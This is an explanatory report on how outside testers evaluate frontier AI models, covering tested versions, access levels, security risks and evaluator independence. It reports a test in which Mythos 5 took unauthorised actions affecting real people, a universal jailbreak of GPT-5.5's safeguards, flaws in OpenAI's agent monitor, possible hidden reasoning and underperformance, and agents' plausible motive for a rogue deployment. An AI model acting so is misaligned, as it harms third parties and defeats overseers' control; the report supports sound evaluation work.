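The model a tester examines can differ from the one the developer then sells. How much this matters depends on what the tester measured. Testing a month-old checkpoint can show that the model is able to break into a network, but not whether filters the developer added last week will stop a customer from using it that way.

### What a result on each version shows

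The tested model can differ from the product in its weights or in its configuration. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so each checkpoint has its own. The configuration is what the developer adds around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, standing instructions (the "system prompt") and tools like internet access. Refusal training changes the weights, so a helpful-only model has different weights from the product. Filters are separate programs that the developer can switch off without changing the model.

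| Version tested | What a result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | A dangerous ability that the released model probably has too | Whether later training added abilities that the checkpoint lacked |
| Near-final model | Roughly what the released model can do | Whether the last changes affected its refusals or filters |
| Helpful-only model | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How the product responds to the same request |
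| Final model, filters off | What someone who got past the filters could do with it | How hard it is to get past them |
| Final configuration, safeguards on | How well the product resists misuse at launch | What the model could do without its safeguards |

Early checkpoints can distort comparisons between models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the model generally did better than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The finished Mythos Preview was probably better than that checkpoint, so the gap between the finished models may be smaller than the one METR found.

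Anthropic described the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that UK AISI tested in 2024 as "near-final". Tests of a near-final model are a better guide to the released model's abilities than to its behaviour. A model is unlikely to learn much chemistry in its last week of training, but developers may still be adjusting its refusals and filters.

Testers who measure a model's ability want its safeguards off, because a determined attacker may get past them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives more detail on one such test, in which Mythos 5 took the unauthorised actions. With internet access on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards off, UK AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

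The public version's safeguards might have blocked the hacking before it went that far, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often Fable 5 would do this for a customer. The result is more relevant to vetted users of Mythos 5, who have some of those safeguards relaxed. It also depends on the model's internet access, which was standard in UK AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

Testers who measure safeguards need the exact configuration that customers will get. A release can depend on tests of both capabilities and safeguards, as it did for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The safety of this public version therefore depends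 on those safeguards, which a test of Mythos 5.1 would not have checked.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that UK AISI couldn't verify

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI rated it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview, a model of similar hacking ability, from the general public. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards that make GPT-5.5 refuse worrying hacking requests unless they come from people OpenAI has vetted.

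UK AISI also attacked those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across many harmful requests, and anyone who had this one could have used the model's hacking abilities without being vetted.

OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. But UK AISI was unable to run proper tests to "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to wording quoted in Transformer, which doesn't explain why.

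These accounts are compatible. OpenAI's statement concerns jailbreaks already found and confirmed, and a developer can block all of those and still be vulnerable to a new one. UK AISI needed six hours of expert effort to find a new one. To learn whether OpenAI's changes had made that harder, UK AISI would have had to run a new round of attacks on the launch configuration, lasting at least as long. The six-hour figure therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and UK AISI has no equivalent figure for the ones customers got.

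Outsiders took part in the later red-teaming, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Gray Swan and FAR.AI had looked for jailbreaks of this kind. Transformer therefore slightly overstated the case when it concluded that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release, though the public did learn the result from OpenAI. The fix may well work, as Transformer accepts, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans accounts that raise too many concerns.

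Although UK AISI's safeguard result is out of date, its findings on hacking ability still apply to the released product, because new filters don't make a model worse at hacking. If a developer wrote only that UK AISI had "tested the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards", readers couldn't tell that only the capability findings were still current.

UK AISI could still attack the public version of GPT-5.5 after launch. This would be more useful than testing Fable 5.1 to learn about Mythos 5.1, because it would test the version in question. But by then, anyone who found a weakness could already exploit it.

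The same gap can appear when outsiders test a company's internal safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this. METR and Redwood specified, though, that their findings apply to the monitoring system as it existed on and before July 21.

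Every safeguard test needs a date, because even a test of the final configuration covers only the configuration in place on launch day. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did "at launch", which suggests that it adjusted Fable 5's filters later.

### The three parts of access

Two testers with the same version can have very different access to it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester, and how long the tester has.

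With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. This can be little more than the access a customer has. But Charnock and colleagues also classify access as black-box when the tester has several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn the filters on or off. A card that mentions only "black-box access" could therefore describe a weak test or a fairly strong one.

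Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the model's answers, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. It can also let testers fine-tune the model on data they choose. A little extra training can bring out abilities that prompts don't.

White-box access lets a tester examine the whole model, including its activations (the internal signals it produces as it works), and retrain it towards a goal the tester defines. With this access, a tester could look for internal signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming, rather than having to infer this from its answers.

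The information a developer can disclose falls into four groups: training data, the settings of the released product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For test results, minimal disclosure is only a statement of what the developer found. Substantial disclosure adds methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts.

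They combine these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Business days | Proposed match in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning and control of the filters | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 | "Best practice" |
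| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds product settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internals and filters, and custom retraining | Adds the contents of datasets, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules for staff access | More than 20 | "More innovative" methods |

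Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. They would consider AL3 when a release decision depends on the results of the outside evaluation, or when new tools make white-box access safe enough.

Charnock and colleagues assigned one of these levels to each of the three standards in the EU code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The code itself does not mention the levels. They support AL1 partly with a rule about monitoring after release, which requires that outsiders get the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning. They argue that testers before release should get the same access, since the costs and security risks are similar. A developer could reply that an unreleased model is more sensitive than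 one already on sale.

The case for AL2 draws on several precedents. OpenAI has previously offered fine-tuning and word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards' design, known weaknesses and filter scores. But Charnock and colleagues cite no single test that combined all of this, so their "state of the art" is a composite of the best access from different cases. AL3 goes further than anything they could find for a closed model, and much of the evidence for its benefits comes from models that anyone can download.

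They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that developers may give more access in private than they disclose. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

AL1 is supposed to involve "minimal information", yet it includes the architecture of the filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere treat as substantial disclosure. They also write that evaluators at AL1 lack time to rerun tests, but they set the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2. Most of the dated tests in the previous section were shorter than that, so they would not meet even AL1's minimum. Classifying each part of access separately is more informative than assigning a single level.

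### Classifying two tests by METR

METR's account of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 is one of the easier ones to classify. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the factors that keep it under control. METR also interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research.

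| Part of access | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Black-box, with visible reasoning | Black-box, with no further detail in METR's list of evidence |
| Information | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | "A small amount" |
| Time | 10 business days | Not in METR's list of evidence |
| Closest level | Parts of AL1, with half the time | Too little detail to classify |

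Even the fuller account leaves some doubt. Benchmark scores count as substantial information if they came with methods and sample sizes, but METR mentions neither in its list of evidence. The list also doesn't include a helpful-only version of the model. That omission would be serious in a test of hacking or biology, but it hardly matters here. One of METR's tasks was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which Mythos 5.1 has no obvious reason to refuse.

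The entry for Mythos 5 is harder to use because METR doesn't describe the "small amount of additional information" it received, which could be a few benchmark scores or a short email. Two sentences from METR or the developer would fix this without revealing the information itself.

Readers also cannot tell from an access level what the tester was trying to find out. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, again through the API over 10 business days. It wrote that it had not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

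### Why answers can matter more than prompts

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR received the model's reasoning traces, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. It also received OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist".

The reasoning traces can help a tester see whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because it held back. But if the developer had penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might have learned to hide it. A tester would struggle to discover this by sending more prompts, whereas the developer can say whether it trained the model this way. METR asked OpenAI a question of this kind a few months later, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

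OpenAI also stated that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Charnock and colleagues treat such statements as minimal disclosure. METR could learn from one that it had missed something, but it couldn't check the statement without seeing OpenAI's results.

The public saw less than METR did. METR says OpenAI had the right to approve its text because METR had received sensitive information. Sato, who answered readers' questions for METR, said METR had removed details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning, and context about its interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. But without the exact wording, readers can't tell whether an assurance covered a particular concern, or whether OpenAI's answer later turned out to be wrong.

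METR has come to rely more on developers' information as its own tests have become too easy. Its hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It judged that the model's progress was roughly on trend, relying partly on extra evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's information and the trend in earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement.

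### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 lets readers directly compare testing a model through an API with studying it from inside the company. METR (2026) published a summary, dated September 23, that drew on API access and some information from Anthropic. The summary referred readers to a separate assessment for a broader view based on "much more internal information". That assessment calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests that METR did not have the final version.

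METR's separate assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models.

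METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The opening of the Scripps News report *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentioned the doubling but not that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

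The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

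Nobody could have reached these conclusions by prompting Mythos 5.2, because prompts show what one model can do, but not how quickly Anthropic is improving its models or why. METR had seen Anthropic's compute data, for instance, so it could check whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration, and it was confident that it did not. It was much less certain of its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

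METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2x, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speedup above 2x "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

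The public sentence could be true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the company thought it was. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

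Reading a private report is not enough to verify it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning but had no other evidence to check the facts the company had chosen to include. The November assessment had a firmer basis because it drew on interviews and internal data.

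Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the METR team's new arrangement as "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The figures of six people and two and a half full-time staff needn't conflict, since the six may also have other work.

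METR's "employee-like" access still had limits. Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. If METR had not disclosed this, readers might have assumed that it had looked and found nothing wrong.

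The assessment also fits awkwardly into AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues designed for tests of dangerous abilities. METR had far more information about the company than most testers get, but it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. A single label would not show both facts.

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone else with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

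Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Other researchers can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they can't repeat METR's interviews.

### The costs of deeper access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what testers get. A criminal could use a helpful-only model or a tester's notes on how to bypass the filters. Even word probabilities carry some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that people can analyse them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. With white-box access, a thief might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

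Testers who work with several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, the organisation used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. This access let METR study whether AI agents inside these companies could run without human knowledge, which a test of public models would not have shown. It also gave a small nonprofit confidential information from four competitors.

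Attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

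RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map these dangers. It held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from evaluators and leading AI developers. In the resulting report, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven categories of risk:

- model theft;
- capability reconstruction;
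- model manipulation;
- jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that persists.

METR's stolen key and exposed connection fit two of these categories.

The report then rates six types of access against each category, from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. This is more useful than a general warning that access is dangerous, because a developer can see which protection a particular test needs. The ratings are indicative, though, and come from expert discussion. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access evaluators get, but the report does not necessarily represent its views.

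Hurel and colleagues match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar computer security principles: testers should get only what they need, for a limited time, and everyone should plan for a break-in. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of what testers do, and on-site rooms where testers can read documents.

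Some of this is already happening. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, so that a leak by one employee reveals less. Anthropic gave the METR team its own equipment and workspace, which resembles the on-site arrangement. The eleven-week assessment is good evidence that a company can share sensitive information with outsiders without giving them copies of its models.

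Staff time is a harder problem. Someone at the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the tester, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues propose a dedicated contact person and standard terms such as AEF-1, so that the parties don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. They also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This doesn't quite follow, because a company that volunteers for a ten-day API test may not find deeper access worthwhile.

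The security argument is much weaker against some of the easiest improvements. Telling a tester which checkpoint it has adds almost no risk of theft, because the tester is already using it. Giving testers a few more days with the launch configuration also adds almost no risk of theft, although it might delay the release. For GPT-5.5, testers could have used those days to check whether the new safeguards worked.

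White-box access needs stronger protection, and several groups are working on ways to provide this access without giving testers the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing services, describes a proposal by Pour Demain, a Brussels organisation where one of Charnock's co-authors works. The tester would examine a model's activations and change some of them inside a protected environment that restricts and monitors what data can leave. The developer would keep control of the weights, and the tester would get proof that they were the correct ones.

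That proof would help a tester that otherwise has to take the developer's word for which version it has. It would cover filters only if the developer ran them inside the same environment. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the approach. Charnock and colleagues write that such methods need to become more efficient on large computations, and that some require all parties to be online at the same time.

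## Judging how independent the testers were

Developers often call their testers "independent", but a tester can be independent in some respects and not others. For example, a tester that sees a developer's confidential information usually gives up some freedom to publish in return, as METR did with GPT-5.

| Question | Where the answer usually is | How often system cards give it |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, in money or free use of models? | The tester's funding policy or its own report; the developer's general policy | Seldom |
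| Who chose the testers and the tests? | The card's account of each test; the Future of Life Institute's survey | Sometimes for the tests, seldom for the testers |
| Who could edit or block the text? | A note at the top of the tester's report | Seldom |
| Who could end the arrangement? | The contract, which is usually confidential | Almost never |
| What other ties did the tester have? | Company announcements, staff biographies, the tester's conflict-of-interest policy | Seldom |

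The last column is a rough judgement, not a count, but it is consistent with most testing contracts being confidential. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use non-public information.

### Who pays, and in what form

OpenAI promises never to tie assessors' pay to their results, but a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset its client. OpenAI also says only that "some" assessors decline payment, so the policy doesn't show who accepted it for any particular model.

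Free use of models also matters when judging independence. METR refuses AI companies' money, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it access and free usage. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and would presumably find the free usage expensive to replace.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discloses its funding in unusual detail. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, and it promises to disclose any it does. Readers can use these figures to decide how far to discount a favourable Transluce report on either company.

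Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is harder to judge. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture would place staff inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet.

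Anthropic announced this on September 18, 2026. The same day, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators working inside a company should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition, but it may well meet Anthropic's October definition of independence, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one client. Some of the letter's signatories work for evaluators that could compete with Accenture, so they have an interest in the stricter definition, but it is also what most readers would expect "independent" to mean.

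### Who chooses the tests and the testers

Outside evaluators have more freedom in some kinds of work than in others. OpenAI asks independent laboratories to apply their own methods to an open-ended question. Specialists who probe a model bring their own scenarios but answer through structured surveys. Outside reviewers of gpt-oss studied tests that OpenAI had designed and run, and could only recommend changes. Readers can therefore largely tell who chose the tests if a card states which kind of work each tester did.

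The choice of tester gets less attention. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries some experts. A developer could favour whichever evaluator had been most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. If a tester disappears from a developer's cards after an unfavourable report, that is weak evidence of such favouritism, because testers also drop out for ordinary reasons, as METR did with GPT-5.5.

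### Who can change or block the text

A review right is a developer's contractual power to read, edit or approve an evaluator's text before publication. METR's summaries of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 both open with a "Note on independence" that discloses a review right. In each case, METR worked under an unpaid agreement to assess the model's effect on AI research and development. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic "had the opportunity to review and edit the text", and METR approved the final version, which went into the system card.

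The sign-off matters because it let METR refuse changes it disagreed with. But the note doesn't say whether Anthropic changed the draft, or whether any changes were minor, such as correcting a date, or softened a conclusion.

METR used the same wording for Claude Opus 5.5, so it seems to be standard. Its June 2026 summary for Mythos 5 does not open with a note. Anthropic may have had the same rights then, but it is safest to record the terms of that test as "not stated".

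OpenAI had more power over METR's GPT-5 report in 2025. According to METR, the evaluation took place under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. The communications team's involvement casts more doubt on the wording than the legal team's, because communications staff look after the company's reputation, while lawyers have an obvious reason to look for trade secrets.

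In November 2025, OpenAI described review and approval as its general practice with outside assessors. METR had already published work on earlier OpenAI models, so it may have had looser terms then, or OpenAI may have become stricter since.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this policy let a tester publish its work for research or education only if the use isn't commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester discovers by using them. The definition of an unreleased model covers individual snapshots, so results from an early checkpoint could remain confidential after the finished model is released. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

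The contract's terms are also confidential, so a tester bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission to publish a note on independence. The lack of a note may therefore mean only that the tester couldn't get permission. OpenAI evidently gave METR permission, because it approved a report that disclosed OpenAI's power to approve it. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other contracts may differ.

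### METR's pilot with four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tried to combine deep access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with control over its own text. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

METR examined whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", METR's term for agents that run without human knowledge or permission. No developer would have chosen to advertise this finding, so it is good evidence that METR controlled its conclusions.

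A weakness of the pilot, though, was that a company could leave silently. If one had withdrawn after reading a damning private report, the public would have seen results only from the companies that stayed. METR's website lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not one of the four in the report. This doesn't show that Amazon withdrew, because METR may have worked with it separately. A rule that METR would name every company that joined would have removed the doubt.

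METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped its choices, which readers could not have learned from a contract. Such a need could affect which questions a tester asks or how hard it presses for evidence, even if the tester never changes a finding to please someone.

The terms of METR's work varied a great deal between documents:

| METR document | What the developer could do | What METR disclosed about the changes |
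|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Approve or refuse the whole text | The kinds of detail METR had removed |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence METR could publish | Companies had no editorial control |
| Summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, September to November 2026 | Review and edit, with METR's sign-off | Nothing in the note |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor wording changes, same conclusions |
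| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed, with a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

METR published the last of these on November 5 and its summary for Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Both documents were about Anthropic, but they were published on different terms. Anthropic could edit the shorter one, while its stated power over the longer one was to remove non-public information. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each document, even if they have already decided whether METR is independent.

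### Who can end the arrangement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators such as METR should work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

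Gyges is right about this, but the same is true of nearly every outside tester, including governments that rely on voluntary agreements. A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it still depends on the developer to keep sharing models. UK AISI, for example, tested Mythos 5 but then got no early access to Mythos 5.1.

Some evidence suggests that testers can criticise a company and keep their access. UK AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring, and OpenAI still gave it access to GPT-6 Astra before release in the autumn. METR (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report as inadequate, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. These cases make it less likely that either company simply retaliates against critical testers, but they don't show what a tester might have left out to avoid risking its access.

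A contract can protect a tester's current report but can't easily oblige a company to invite the tester back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 for this gap. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. That funding would be much easier to guarantee if it didn't come from the company under evaluation.

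Some measures that companies have discussed could make evaluators more dependent. According to Reuters, these include having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival. But if it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator would rely on one developer for access and could not run embedded studies of several companies at once.

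### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

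The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job included briefing METR may still have shared something without permission, and OpenAI may have responded too harshly. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what information OpenAI was concerned about, whether METR's agreement covered it and how the company had treated similar breaches.

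Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. METR relies on interviews and questionnaires for things it can't learn from a model, so this could make its work worse even if nobody edits what it writes. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to allow candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but the letter's clause on retaliation protects evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. A system card could help by stating whether testers could approach staff directly and whether managers sat in on the conversations.

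### Testers with other ties

Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5, and whether it counts as independent of OpenAI depends on the definition. The EU code's test is whether an evaluator depends on the developer, and Microsoft could plausibly argue that it doesn't. But its large stake in OpenAI would rule it out under Anthropic's definition, which excludes evaluators with equity in the company. Transluce's policy classes Microsoft as an AI developer in its own right.

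Microsoft also builds products on OpenAI's models, so it has a reason to find serious flaws before its customers do. Its red team's unfavourable findings therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but its favourable findings are less convincing because of Microsoft's stake.

For contracted red-teaming, who can publish the results matters more than who paid for the work. A specialist paid by a developer to find jailbreaks has little reason to hide one, since finding them is how the specialist earns the next contract. But the developer usually decides whether the public hears about the results.

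Government testers don't have a commercial stake in the model, but they answer to politicians who may want their country's companies to succeed. Critics worried for this reason when the White House asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. A developer could accurately state in its card that CAISI received no payment without telling readers anything about this kind of pressure.

Personal ties are the hardest to trace, and METR's refusal to take company money does not remove them. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed accountants' independence rules, which generally bar them from auditing people they have lived with or dated.

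*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund safety work. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation in the AI Evaluator Forum, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a philanthropic AI programme. A METR board member used to advise Transluce. Agreement between two evaluators is somewhat weaker evidence if they share people and donors.

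In a second essay, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister works at the company he is testing. He has given her his shares in the company, and the investor he pitched for its early funding also funds his new organisation through a charity. Partway through the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that much of this would go undetected under AEF-1, because it doesn't adequately cover pending job offers, recent employment, relatives, or donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

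The example is deliberately extreme, and a possible motive for bias does not prove that anyone changed a finding. The field is also small, and many people who understand the most advanced models learned about them by working for a developer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. That would probably reduce conflicts, but it would also shrink the pool of testers. Disclosure and recusal would shrink it less. Transluce, for instance, bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems.

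### Do review rights destroy independence?

The case against review rights is that a developer can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate and unaltered. If a company commissions ten evaluations, six of them reassuring, and blocks two of the other four, 75% of the published reports will be reassuring, compared with 60% of all ten. A veto can also have an effect without being used, because an evaluator who expects the developer to object to a sentence may leave it out.

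Developers reply that without some control they couldn't share secrets at all. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators accept much of this. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and says they discuss it only by codename. The access has also produced findings that no outsider could have reached alone, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. A company's review can also catch honest mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors.

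The reply justifies letting a developer remove secrets, but not letting it rewrite conclusions or stop publication altogether. A developer worried about a training figure can delete it without having its communications team approve the surrounding paragraph. The Frontier Risk Report shows that four large competitors were willing to share internal models without editorial control, so the wider powers can't always be necessary.

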